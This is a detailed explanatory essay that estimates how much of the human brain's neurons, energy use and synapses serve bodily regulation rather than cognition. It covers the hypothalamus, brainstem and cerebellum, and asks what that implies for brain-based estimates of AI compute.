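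The dispute over the total makes little difference to the dedicated share. If the rest of the brain has 0.69 billion neurons, its share is 0.7 per cent of a total of 99 billion and 1.1 per cent of a total of 61 billion. The number of neurons in the cortex is just as uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Goriely accepts that comparisons between parts of the brain may still be valid if the same bias affects every part. The bias is not quite the same here, because NeuN misses particular kinds of cell and the count leaves out the medulla, which is a regulatory region. These gaps affect the share more than the size of the total does.

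### Few neurons can still do a lot of computation

Regulatory neurons may each take more computation than average to model. There is some reason to think that neurons in the rest of the brain are large, and larger neurons have room for more synapses. *All brains are made of this* compares many species and brain regions and reports that the number of glia (support cells) per neuron rises almost in proportion to the average mass of a neuron, including its branches. Applied to the ratios in the table, that relationship implies that the average neuron in the rest of the brain is about three times as heavy as one in the cortex and about 70 times as heavy as one in the cerebellum. However, many of the glia in the brainstem wrap fibres that only pass through it, so the true difference is probably smaller.

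Firing rates could matter more, since some regulatory neurons fire all the time. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the brain's neurons are dedicated to regulating the body, and that each has three times as many synapses as the average neuron elsewhere in the brain and receives ten times as many spikes through each synapse. They would then account for 13 per cent of all spikes arriving at synapses. Nobody has measured either multiplier across the regulatory regions, and constant activity on that scale would be detectable in the brain's energy use.

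The regulatory regions also stand out for the variety of their cells. In the past few years, several groups have identified thousands of cell types in the mouse brain by measuring which genes are active in millions of individual cells, and have built atlases of where each type is found. According to Chen and Macosko, who worked on one of the atlases, the greatest variety is in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the thalamus and the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be the most varied region, but different areas of the cortex mostly share the same types, as do different areas of the cerebellum.

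Swallowing may illustrate why a small region might need so many. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order. It also has to take account of breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and adjust to what is in the mouth and stomach. Chen and Macosko compare such circuits to the "business logic" in commercial software, such as the rules of a tax code, where a programmer has to write a separate rule for each case.

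The large number of cell types in the hypothalamus is weak evidence that it does a lot of computation. The variety suggests that the genome needs a lot of information to specify the hypothalamus, but a long list of rules can take very few operations to run. Tax software, for example, may contain thousands of rules and still run on a cheap laptop.

### The learning and steering subsystems

Chen and Macosko explain the pattern with Steven Byrnes's theory, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, which is the main input region of the basal ganglia. Its outputs are of little use at first and become useful as it learns during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules that evolution has built in. It produces reflexes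 and innate drives, and it sends the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns. Byrnes estimates that the steering subsystem makes up under 10 per cent of the brain's volume and the learning subsystem the rest.

On this view, the learning subsystem grows by adding copies of the same few components, much as engineers enlarge an artificial neural network, while the steering subsystem grows by adding new components, because each drive or reflex poses a different problem. The atlases fit this view well, and experiments on particular cell groups also support it. In rodents, stimulating specific populations in the deep brain can produce thirst, nausea or itching. Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, adds evidence from fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that signal to separate compartments of a learning centre, as one would expect if a brain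 used many specialised teaching signals.

These findings show that the deep brain contains specialised circuits for innate drives, but not that the brain has only two subsystems or that the boundary lies where Byrnes draws it. The atlases group cells into types by gene activity, and cells of different types may do the same computation. The steering subsystem isn't fixed either. Chen and Macosko accept that puberty, body fat and social dominance can change the strength of its drives. Some drives may not be confined to one region, and curiosity, for instance, might depend partly on how the cortex works. Marblestone, who finds the theory persuasive, describes it as "far from validated in its details". Neither his support nor the preprint independently confirms the theory, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea and thank Marblestone for conversations about it.

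Even if the theory is right, steering covers much more than bodily regulation. Chen and Macosko include compassion, social bonding and curiosity among the innate drives. Marblestone describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company. The superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, detects motion, faces and threats, none of which concerns the body's internal state. Meanwhile, the insula belongs to the learning subsystem, along with the rest of the cortex.

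Byrnes expects that a brain-like AI could do without hunger but would need some steering signals, probably including something like curiosity early in its training. An engineer who deleted the whole steering subsystem to save computation might end up with a system that never learned much. The figure of under 10 per cent is therefore neither an estimate of the share dedicated to regulating the body nor a measure of how much an engineer could safely remove.

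### The range for the dedicated share

The evidence suggests that between a few hundredths of 1 per cent and about 1 per cent of the brain's neurons are dedicated to regulating the body. The low estimate is roughly the hypothalamus's share of neurons. It includes some neurons that have other jobs, but leaves out the medulla. The high estimate counts every neuron in the "rest of the brain" group as regulatory, including those in the basal ganglia and thalamus, and adds a small allowance for the medulla and for cells that NeuN missed. Most neurons in that group do something else, so the true share is probably well below 1 per cent. By mass, the upper limit is much higher, at about 8 per cent plus the medulla.

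## How much of the brain's energy goes to regulating the body?

Signalling uses a lot of energy, so energy use is a rough check on whether the few neurons in the regulatory regions do more work than you would expect from their number. Reasonable evidence suggests that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5 per cent. It doesn't follow that the other 95 per cent goes on keeping us alive, though people often use this reasoning to argue that most of the brain's work serves the body.

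### How to build an energy budget

Cells get energy by breaking down adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule they make mainly using glucose and oxygen. Neurons use much of their ATP to pump ions, which are electrically charged atoms. A resting neuron keeps sodium outside and potassium inside, which maintains a steady voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential. When a neuron spikes or receives a signal at a synapse, some sodium enters. Pumps then push it out again, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions. Researchers can therefore calculate how much ATP a signal uses from the amount of sodium it lets in.

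David Attwell and Simon Laughlin used this method in 2001 to estimate an energy budget for the rat's cortex, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. The review *Synapses* gives their results: spikes took 47 per cent of the energy, the currents that signals set off in receiving cells 34 per cent, resting potentials 13 per cent, and the recycling of chemical messengers and related processes 6 per cent. Their estimate for spikes was too high because they relied on data from the squid's giant axon, which wastes much more energy than mammalian axons do. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the sodium that enters a mammalian axon during a spike is only 25 per cent above the theoretical minimum.

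Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, revised the budget accordingly. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives their new cost for a spike as about 1.19 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. At four spikes a second, that comes to:

1.19 × 10⁸ × 4 ≈ 4.8 × 10⁸ ATP per neuron per second

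Grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, uses about 2.2 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per neuron per second in rodents. Spikes use about a fifth of this energy, and the currents in receiving cells use about half.

The assumed firing rate matters a lot and may be too high for people. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that an average above 3.1 spikes per second would use more energy than the entire human brain does. Carlsmith relied on an energy-based average of about 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex.

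For the human brain, Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025), in *The metabolic costs of cognition*, report separate budgets for grey matter and for white matter, which consists mostly of long insulated axons:

| Use of energy | Grey matter | White matter |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 70% | 18% |
| Resting potentials | 20% | 58% |
| Cell upkeep | 11% | 24% |

(The grey matter column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

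Other methods give broadly similar results. *Energetic cost of brain functional connectivity* compared glucose use with the strength of the links between brain regions, and attributed 30 per cent of the brain's glucose use to basal metabolism, the amount that would remain without any links. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* summarises findings by Hyder and colleagues, who estimated that everything except signalling uses about a fifth of the brain's energy.

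Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) put the share of energy spent on upkeep higher, stating in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* that only about half of the brain's energy use relates directly to processing information. They blocked one kind of upkeep at a time in slices of young rat brain and measured how far oxygen use fell. Renewing the two main components of the cells' internal skeleton accounted for 25 and 22 per cent of oxygen use, and making fats for another 18 per cent. But a slice gets no signals from the rest of the brain, so upkeep probably takes a larger share there than in a living animal.

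All of these budgets sort energy use by mechanism. A synapse that carries information about blood pressure and a synapse that helps someone play chess both count as signalling, so we can't use the budgets to work out how much signalling is about the body. They do show that between a fifth and a half of the energy goes to processes other than signalling, which even a brain that only did mathematics would need.

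### Where the 5 per cent figure comes from

Measuring ATP directly in a human brain is highly invasive, so researchers track glucose and oxygen instead. In positron emission tomography (PET), they inject a radioactive form of glucose called FDG. Brain cells take it up but can't break it down past the first step, so it builds up inside them. The scanner detects the radiation, and tissue that uses more glucose looks brighter. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. When a region becomes more active, its blood flow increases more than its oxygen use. Ordinary fMRI compares one condition with another, so it doesn't measure the total energy used in either.

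Jamadar and her colleagues, whose article is a review, took the whole-brain figure of 5 per cent from a 2010 paper by the neurologist Marcus Raichle rather than measuring it themselves. In *The restless brain*, Raichle (2015) states that tasks often add less than 5 per cent to the brain's resting energy use. He credits Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues with first noticing, more than 50 years earlier, how little difference a task makes.

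Few studies have measured the change in energy use across the whole brain. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (2025) reviews them and reports results ranging from no significant change to a rise of about 10 per cent. Learning a new skill seems to raise energy use the most, and the increase can disappear with practice. Changes in single regions are larger, up to about 50 per cent according to the same review, but a rise in one region often comes with a fall in another.

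Raichle came across those falls by accident. His group routinely scanned people at rest as well as during tasks, and he began subtracting the task scans from the resting scans instead of the other way round. One area near the middle of the brain was more active at rest than during any of the tasks. He collected examples in a folder labelled "MMPA", for mystery medial parietal area. His colleague Gordon Shulman then combined nine PET studies of 134 people and found a network of areas that became less active when people concentrated on something. Researchers now call it the default mode network.

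The 5 per cent figure probably also slightly overestimates the extra energy, at least when it is based on glucose use. *A functional account of stimulation-based aerobic glycolysis* (Theriault, Shaffer and colleagues, 2023) explains that active regions burn some of their extra glucose without oxygen, which yields 2 molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose instead of about 32. Glucose use therefore rises by more than ATP production does.

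### Why subtracting rest from task can't measure regulation

The brain regulates breathing, heart rate and hormones whether someone is doing arithmetic or lying still, so most of that activity cancels out when researchers subtract one scan from the other. Anything else that continues in both conditions also cancels out, including most of the activity in the regions that do the arithmetic.

An invented brain that uses 100 units of energy at rest makes this easier to see:

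| | At rest | During a task |
|---|---|---|
| Regions that perform the task | 30 | 38 |
| Default mode network | 30 | 27 |
| Bodily regulation | 2 | 2 |
| Everything else | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 100 | 105 |

The task adds 5 units, but the regions performing it use 38. Treating the 5 units as all the energy used for thinking would therefore underestimate it by a factor of nearly eight. The increase also doesn't depend on the size of the regulatory share. If regulation used 30 units and everything else 10, the totals would still be 100 and 105.

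The cancellation isn't perfect. A stressful task can speed up the heart, as it does in some chess players, so a little of the 5 per cent could go to regulating the body.

### What the other 95 per cent contains

Jamadar and colleagues write that most of the brain's energy maintains "core homeostatic processes" along with activity unrelated to the task at hand. Their conclusion describes the brain's "homeostatic work of repair, consolidation, and regeneration", which is largely maintenance of the brain's own cells and memories. But a reader could easily take "homeostatic" to mean regulating temperature and blood sugar, which may partly explain the popular reading.

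Cell upkeep and resting potentials account for about 30 per cent of the energy used in grey matter and most of that used in white matter. Some spikes may also count as upkeep. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* cites recent evidence that neurons need some spontaneous firing to prevent toxic by-products from building up. Hungry mice, at least in the visual cortex, save energy by letting their neurons' resting potentials drift further rather than by firing less.

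Perception continues at rest too. People lying in a scanner still hear the machine and feel the table, and some light gets through their eyelids. Much of the brain's processing of this input depends on activity it generates itself. Raichle notes that in the layer of the visual cortex that receives signals from the eyes, fewer than 10 per cent of synapses carry incoming visual information. He thinks the brain's spontaneous activity serves largely to interpret what arrives and predict what comes next.

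People at rest also remember, plan and daydream. These are cognition by any ordinary definition, even though experimenters count them as baseline. But they can't explain all of the spontaneous activity, because its large-scale patterns persist during sleep and under anaesthesia. Some of the rest may be memory consolidation, the process that stabilises recent memories, and some is certainly bodily regulation. Nobody has divided the total between these functions, and a clean division may be impossible, since a single spike could contribute to more than one.

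Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?*, published in June 2025, brought Jamadar's review to a wide audience. The article quotes the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault as saying that the brain's function, in metabolic terms, is "mostly spent on managing your body". In the same sentence, he includes "navigating a complicated external environment", which involves perception, memory and planning, so his claim is much broader than saying that most of the energy goes to heart rate and digestion. According to the article, researchers don't know precisely how the base load is divided, and Theriault's view that most of it goes to prediction is speculation.

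Theriault's own 2023 review puts signalling at 70 to 75 per cent of the brain's energy use. Bodily regulation could account for much of that signalling, but so could the brain's other activity at rest.

### Estimating the energy used by regulatory regions

Another approach is to ask how much energy the mainly regulatory regions use. This is harder than it sounds, because most of the published figures are for the cortex and cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, combined measurements of glucose use with her counts of neurons in six species of rodent and primate. A neuron in the cortex used nearly 20 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, on average. Multiplying her averages by the number of human neurons, and comparing the results with her figure for the whole human brain, gives:

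| Part of the brain | Glucose (micromoles per minute) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grey matter of the cortex | 240 | 51% |
| Cerebellum | 60 | 13% |
| Everything else | 168 | 36% |
| Whole brain | 468 | 100% |

The last part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, but also the basal ganglia, the thalamus and all the white matter beneath the cortex, which weighs far more than the regulatory regions. Its figure is also calculated by subtracting two uncertain numbers from another. The cortical average varied by about a third between species, which alone could change the result by 80 micromoles in either direction.

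Estimating from mass gives a more useful figure:

share of energy = (mass of the region ÷ mass of the brain) × (its energy use per gram ÷ the brain's average per gram)

The hypothalamus weighs about 4 grams. If the regulatory cell groups in the brainstem weigh another 10 grams, which is a guess, together they make up 0.9 per cent of a 1,509-gram brain. At the brain's average rate of energy use, they would use 0.9 per cent of its energy, or 0.16 of its roughly 17 watts. They might well use more than average, since they consist largely of grey matter. BioNumbers' *Brain energy usage* quotes Attwell and Laughlin's figures of 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute for the cortex, against 21 for the whole brain. At the top of the cortical range, the regulatory regions would use 2.2 per cent of the brain's energy, or 0.38 watts.

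Some brainstem neurons use a lot of energy. *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation* models the cells that locate a sound by comparing when it reaches each ear. Each uses 6.2 × 10⁹ ATP per second to process its inputs, over four times Attwell and Laughlin's estimate for a typical large neuron in the cortex. These cells don't regulate the body, but they show that estimates for the cortex may not apply to the brainstem. However, the deep parts of the brain have fewer than half as many neurons per gram as the cortex and its white matter, so tissue there may not use much energy per gram even if each neuron uses a lot.

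A much more generous estimate would count everything outside the cortex and cerebellum as regulatory, including the basal ganglia and thalamus, and add 10 grams for the medulla. Even if all of that tissue ran at the highest cortical rate, it would use only about 20 per cent of the brain's energy. The rest goes to the cortex, the cerebellum and the white matter that connects them. Regulating the body could therefore use most of the brain's energy only if the cortex did much of the regulating. Katsumi and colleagues propose this when they describe allostasis as a whole-brain phenomenon, but energy measurements can't show whether they are right. Jamadar and colleagues report that the regions that use the most energy for signalling, up to 67 per cent more than sensory and motor areas, support reading, memory and emotion. This fits both the idea that resting energy mostly supports cognition and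 Katsumi's proposal, in which the same regions would also help regulate the body.

### Patients who are unaware but still alive

After severe brain injury, some people are left in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, formerly called the vegetative state. They open their eyes and have periods of sleep and waking but give no sign of awareness. With feeding and nursing care they can live for years, so their brains must still regulate at least the body's basic functions.

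Stender, Mortensen and colleagues (2016), in *The Minimal Energetic Requirement of Sustained Awareness after Brain Injury*, measured glucose use in 131 patients with disorders of consciousness and 28 healthy people. Brain injury interferes with the usual ways of converting a PET scan into an absolute rate, so the researchers compared each brain with the tissue around it in the head, which the injury had not affected. They then averaged across the cortex of the better-preserved hemisphere:

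| Group | Glucose use in the cortex, relative to healthy people |
|---|---|
| Unresponsive | 38% |
| Minimally conscious (limited but definite signs of awareness) | 56% |
| Recovering from the minimally conscious state | 63% |

A cut-off at 42 per cent of normal energy use correctly separated unresponsive from minimally conscious patients in 88 per cent of cases. Eleven unresponsive patients were above the cut-off. Within a year, eight had regained consciousness and three had died. Stender and colleagues conclude that awareness needs at least this much energy, but accept that their data can't show that a lack of energy causes the lack of awareness.

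The 38 per cent is a kind of upper limit for bodily regulation. If patients can breathe and keep their hearts beating with the cortex running at 38 per cent of its normal rate, those functions don't need the other 62 per cent. Much of the 38 per cent must go to cell upkeep and resting potentials, which take about 30 per cent of the energy in healthy grey matter. But the remaining 8 per cent can't be taken as regulation's share, because the patients' averages include damaged areas, and dead tissue needs no upkeep.

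The reduction also affected every part of the cortex that the researchers analysed, and energy use was more uniform across the cortex in unresponsive patients than in healthy people. If keeping these patients alive required heavy activity in some part of the cortex, one might expect energy use there to have stayed close to normal. The analysis left out very small regions, so it could have missed a small area like this.

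However, the limit applies only to basic regulation. Nurses feed the patients, give them water and keep them warm, and the patients don't stand up, run or prepare for a meal. The missing 62 per cent could include a good deal of anticipatory regulation that healthy people rely on but patients in bed do not. Stender and colleagues also measured only the cortex, because their method could not reliably locate deeper structures in badly deformed brains, so we don't know from their study how much energy the hypothalamus and brainstem were using.

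### From watts to compute

Someone who mistook the 95 per cent for bodily regulation might cut a brain-based compute estimate by a factor of 20, from 10¹⁵ to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. This would be the same error as counting only 5 units in the invented brain above, where the regions performing the task used 38. A machine that could do only the extra 5 per cent would lack most of the activity the task depends on, including perception and memory.

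Removing the mainly regulatory regions would barely change estimates based on the brain's power. Subtracting 2.2 per cent of that power lowers the ceiling in Carlsmith's limit method from 7 × 10²¹ bits per second to 6.8 × 10²¹. *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes an older estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle that also starts from the brain's power. Merkle assumed in 1989 that 10 watts are available for signalling and that a spike uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules each time it jumps from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next. Dividing the power by the energy per jump gives 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps per second, and the same deduction would leave 1.96 × 10¹⁵. Using 10 watts rather than 17 or 20 changes the result far more than removing the regulatory regions does.

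Energy use also helps to estimate the deduction in Carlsmith's preferred method, which would be a fraction of the spikes that arrive at synapses. Synaptic transmission takes 49 per cent of the energy in grey matter and perhaps 40 per cent in the whole brain. If each signal takes about the same energy everywhere, regions with 2.2 per cent of the brain's energy could account for at most 5.5 per cent of synaptic transmission, even if they used all of it for this. That limit is well below the 13 per cent in the earlier example of regulatory neurons that fire unusually fast, mainly because that example assumed 430 million such neurons, while 14 grams of tissue would hold only about 80 million at the typical density of the deep brain.

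Energy use is an imperfect guide to computation. William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021) divided the energy used by the human cortex into communication (sending spikes and releasing chemical messengers) and computation (a neuron combining its inputs). By their estimate, which Jamadar and colleagues cite, communication uses 35 times as much energy as computation. A region could therefore use a lot of energy mainly because its axons are long.

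Carlsmith counts operations, and combining inputs takes the same number of operations however little energy a neuron spends on it. Levy and Calvert's energy figures are therefore not a reason to cut a compute estimate by a factor of 36. Their division also doesn't separate regulating the body from cognition, because the reflex that corrects blood pressure and the recognition of a face both require neurons to combine inputs and send the result elsewhere.

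## What does the cerebellum do with most of the neurons?

The cerebellum has 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, so it could affect a discount far more than the hypothalamus and brainstem do. If a machine with no body didn't need a cerebellum, an estimate based on the number of neurons would fall by a factor of five, while one based on mass would fall by only a tenth. Neurologists long thought that the cerebellum did little except coordinate movement. If so, most of the brain's neurons would be of little use to a program that only writes code.

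### How the circuit works

Axons from the cortex end in the pons, where neurons relay their signals to the cerebellum, mostly to the opposite side. The axons of these relay neurons are called mossy fibres. Other mossy fibres come from the spinal cord and the balance organs.

Mossy fibres end on granule cells, tiny cells that make up nearly all of the cerebellum's 69 billion neurons. Each granule cell has about four dendrites and receives signals from about four mossy fibres, so its firing depends on a small combination of inputs. One cell might fire when a reach begins while the elbow is bent. Each granule cell's axon rises towards the surface and splits into a T, whose arms are called parallel fibres because they run alongside those of other granule cells. Parallel fibres pass through the wide, flat dendrites of the Purkinje cells. Each Purkinje cell receives about 100,000 inputs from parallel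 fibres.

Purkinje cells provide the only output of the cerebellum's folded outer layer. When they fire, they suppress neurons in the deep nuclei, clusters of cells at the centre of the cerebellum. The deep nuclei send signals to the thalamus, which passes them back to the cerebral cortex.

Each Purkinje cell also has a second kind of input, a single climbing fibre from the inferior olive in the medulla. In the classic theory, which David Marr, James Albus and Masao Ito developed around 1970, this fibre carries a teaching signal. It fires in response to an error, such as a missed reach, and changes the strength of the parallel-fibre synapses that were active just before. After enough errors, the Purkinje cell responds differently to the same situation. Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, describe the result as an internal model, which can predict the effects of a movement before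 sensory feedback arrives. They suggest that the same circuit could learn to predict the next word in a sentence.

The circuit looks much the same throughout the cerebellum, so what a region does seems to depend mainly on where its inputs come from and where its outputs go.

### Counting the synapses

In a 2015 blog post, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers gave most of the numbers needed for a synapse count. He estimated that each granule cell receives about 15 synapses, because each of its four mossy fibres makes several contacts, and that it makes about 100 synapses on Purkinje cells. He put the number of Purkinje cells at about 100 million.

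| Synapses | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mossy fibres to granule cells | 69 billion × 4 to 15 | 0.3 to 1 × 10¹² |
| Granule cells to Purkinje cells, from the granule side | 69 billion × 100 | 7 × 10¹² |
| The same synapses, from the Purkinje side | 100 million × 100,000 | 10 × 10¹² |

The last two rows nearly agree, as they should, because every one of these synapses joins a granule cell to a Purkinje cell. By this count, the cerebellum has roughly 10¹³ synapses. The true number may be lower, since anatomists have usually counted only tens of millions of Purkinje cells in people. The table leaves out some less common cell types, which would add a little.

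Dettmers also states that the average cerebellar neuron has about 25,000 synapses, which can't be right. With 69 billion cerebellar neurons, that would be over 10¹⁵ synapses, more than a hundred times his own figure for the whole brain. The calculation above gives an average of about 150 per neuron.

He gives 5,000 to 15,000 synapses for each neuron in the cortex. With 16.3 billion neurons, the cortex would have 8 × 10¹³ to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The cerebellum therefore has about 4 to 11 per cent of the two regions' synapses. As Carlsmith suspected, this is much closer to its share of mass than to its share of neurons.

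Removing the cerebellum from Carlsmith's calculation reduces the computation for spikes arriving at synapses by about a tenth or less, if firing rates are similar. The computation for deciding whether each neuron fires falls by 80 per cent, because he allows the same amount for every neuron. If the two amounts were equal to begin with, their sum would fall by a little under half.

Even that probably overstates the work saved, since a cell that combines four inputs should take less work to model than one that combines 10,000. Granule cells also use little energy.

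The granule cells may also be redundant, at least for a computer. There are about 700 of them for every Purkinje cell, or more if Purkinje cells are scarcer than Dettmers assumed. Marr and Albus proposed that having so many granule cells spreads a limited set of signals over a huge number of combinations, so that the circuit can learn a response to one situation without spoiling its response to a similar one. A programmer might achieve the same with far fewer units, though nobody has shown how many fewer. If some of these cells are spare, natural selection would put little pressure on an animal to lose them, because they use so little energy.

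### An estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s

Dettmers reached the opposite conclusion about the amount of computation. He estimated that the brain performs 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and that the cerebellum does almost all of it, although he thought the cortex carried out almost all the important functions. By this estimate, the fastest supercomputer of 2013 was nearly two million times slower than the brain, at least when running practical workloads. He used the estimate to argue that a technological singularity, in which machine intelligence far exceeds ours, was unlikely this century.

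His method was to treat each neuron as a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition. Such a network slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, across its input and multiplies at every position. He gave a Purkinje cell a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5 numbers and an input of 100,000 × 5, where each 5 is a number of time steps. Multiplying the two gives 2.5 × 10¹⁰ multiplications per update. With an addition for each multiplication, 200 updates a second and 100 million cells, the total is:

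2.5 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 200 × 10⁸ = 10²¹ FLOP/s

That is close to his published figure. The same arithmetic for his 50 billion granule cells gives about 9 × 10¹⁶, less than 0.01 per cent of the total. So the estimate depends almost entirely on Purkinje cells, which are about one in a thousand of the brain's neurons, and on the size of their filter.

The filter is hard to justify because it multiplies each input by 50,000 different numbers, while a synapse has one strength at a time. One multiplication and one addition per synapse, at the same 200 updates a second, would come to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 250,000 times less. Dettmers chose convolution partly because it describes how electric charge spreads through dendrites. He acknowledged that simpler equations reproduce neurons' activity well enough, but objected that they are hard to train. He also regarded his figure as a lower bound because it omits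 the chemistry inside cells. That omission is a reason to doubt any low estimate of the brain's computation, but it doesn't specifically support a high figure for the cerebellum.

### Most of the cerebellum is linked to cognition

Researchers can't follow single axons from the cortex to the cerebellum in living people, but they can look for places whose activity rises and falls together. Buckner, Krienen and colleagues did this in *The organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2011), using fMRI scans of 1,000 young adults at rest. They matched each point in the cerebellum to the cortical network with the most similar activity. To test the method, they had 26 people move a foot, a hand or the tongue, and the active spots in the front of the cerebellum matched the locations estimated from the resting scans. A map made from 500 people also closely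 resembled one made from the other 500.

Most of the cerebellum matched association cortex, which combines information from several sources, and only a small part matched the cortex that controls movement and processes touch. Almost half matched just two networks, the default mode network and one that is active during demanding tasks. The researchers found no match for the early visual cortex or the auditory cortex.

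Marek, Siegel and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial and Temporal Organization of the Individual Human Cerebellum*, used the opposite design, with only ten people but more than ten hours of scans from each. They measured how much of the cerebellum and the cortex each kind of network occupies:

| Networks | Cerebellum (volume) | Cortex (surface area) |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 80.2% | 64.8% |
| Movement, including its planning | 19.8% | 19.8% |
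| Vision and hearing | none found | 15.4% |

Nico Dosenbach, the senior researcher, said in Washington University School of Medicine's *Mind's quality control center found in long-ignored brain area* (2018) that "80 percent of the cerebellum is devoted to the smart stuff". The figure is less surprising given that association networks occupy 77 per cent of the cortex when vision and hearing are excluded. The cerebellum may simply represent most of the cortex in rough proportion to its size. Marek and his colleagues did find that the frontoparietal network takes up 23 per cent of the cerebellum and only 10 per cent of the cortex. But *The detailed organization of the human cerebellum estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity* (Xue, Kong and colleagues, 2020) found no consistent excess of this kind in two intensively scanned people.

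Estimates of the share for movement also vary. *Advancing Cerebro-cerebellar Network Imaging with Ultra-high Field (7T) MRI*, a 2026 review, puts it at about a third of the cerebellum's surface. A reasonable range is 20 to 33 per cent for movement and 67 to 80 per cent for cognition, where "cognition" means links to association cortex.

Correlated activity at rest doesn't show that a region helps with a task. For *Functional boundaries in the human cerebellum revealed by a multi-domain task battery*, King, Hernandez-Castillo and colleagues (2019) scanned 24 people for about five and a half hours each while they did 26 tasks, including remembering sequences, generating verbs, judging what other people believe and watching films. After the researchers removed the activity they estimated came from hand and eye movements, strong, distinct patterns remained across most of the cerebellum. They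 used one set of tasks to divide it into ten regions. The boundaries between these regions predicted where activity would change during other tasks much better than the visible folds that anatomists use to divide the cerebellum did.

*A hierarchical atlas of the human cerebellum for functional precision mapping* (Nettekoven, Zhi et al., 2024) combined seven sets of task scans and grouped the cerebellum's regions into four domains: movement; watching or imagining actions; demanding mental tasks; and social, linguistic and spatial tasks. Even the movement domain isn't purely motor. When people read or searched for something on a screen, the part that controls eye movements was more active than the number of eye movements could explain, probably because those tasks require attention.

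None of the four domains is for bodily regulation, but that is only weak evidence that the cerebellum doesn't help regulate the body. The tasks were chiefly motor, cognitive and social, so they were unlikely to reveal a region that responds to a full stomach. The resting maps compared the cerebellum only with the cortex, so they couldn't have detected a direct link to the hypothalamus. Some of the association networks may also help regulate the body. One that Buckner and colleagues label as an attention network probably includes the salience network, to which the insula belongs.

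### Appetite

The best evidence that the cerebellum helps regulate the body concerns eating. In 2021, Low and colleagues compared brain responses to pictures of food in people with and without Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic condition that causes insatiable hunger. According to *Cerebellocerebral connectivity predicts body mass index*, the responses differed significantly only in regions of the cerebellum. Low and colleagues then activated the corresponding cells in rodents, and the animals ate much less.

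*Cerebellum Lecture*, a review of the deep nuclei, describes how the cerebellum can reduce eating. Some neurons in the lateral nucleus, one of the deep nuclei, become active when an animal eats or when an experimenter puts nutrients directly into its gut. They send signals to a midbrain area that releases dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. This raises the background level of dopamine, so the burst that normally follows food stands out less and the animal stops eating sooner.

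The cerebellum and hypothalamus also connect directly in both directions. *Cerebellar Prediction and Feeding Behaviour* reports these connections in rats, cats and monkeys. It also reports that activating the lateral nucleus of the cerebellum in mice reduced eating driven by hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. Another deep cerebellar nucleus affects how the hypothalamus controls signals from the stomach.

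The cells that produce these effects are a fraction of one small nucleus, so they would add almost nothing to the share of the brain dedicated to regulation. But they receive input from Purkinje cells, which in turn receive input from vast numbers of granule cells, and nobody has measured how much of the cerebellum contributes. Even a small fraction would matter in a count of neurons, because one per cent of the cerebellum has 690 million, as many as Azevedo and colleagues counted in everything outside the cortex and cerebellum. That one per cent has only about 0.1 per cent of the brain's synapses. We also don't know whether the contributing granule cells carry information only about food. If they carry anything else, they belong to the involved share.

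### Living without a cerebellum

A few people are born with almost no cerebellum. In 2015, Yu and colleagues described a woman in China who learned at 24 that she was one of them. According to HAPPYneuron's *At 24, she discovers she has no cerebellum*, she first stood at 4 and walked at 7, and she still walked with difficulty and slurred her speech. ScienceAlert's *This woman lived 24 years without knowing she was missing her entire cerebellum* quotes the doctors' report that nobody could understand her speech until she was 6, and that she never ran or jumped and didn't go to school.

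Another patient, known as H.C., died in 1939 at the age of 76, and anatomists discovered that he had no cerebellum only when they dissected his body. Stories circulated that he had been skilled with his hands. In 1994 the neuroscientist Mitchell Glickstein dismissed them as a medical myth, but Boyd challenged Glickstein's account in *Cerebellar agenesis revisited*, using new information about H.C.'s health and employment.

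Such cases show that the body's basic regulation can work without a cerebellum, as it did for decades in H.C.'s case. But Fiez and Stoodley report that every well-studied case has involved problems with both movement and cognition, such as late speech, low intelligence or poor results at school.

It is hard to say how much of this the missing cerebellum caused. Many of the patients have other brain malformations, which could make lacking a cerebellum look more harmful than it is, and someone who never attended school may do badly on tests for that reason alone. On the other hand, many patients die young, so the adults whom doctors describe may be unusually healthy. Small remnants of the cerebellum also usually survive, according to *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants*, a 2022 case study.

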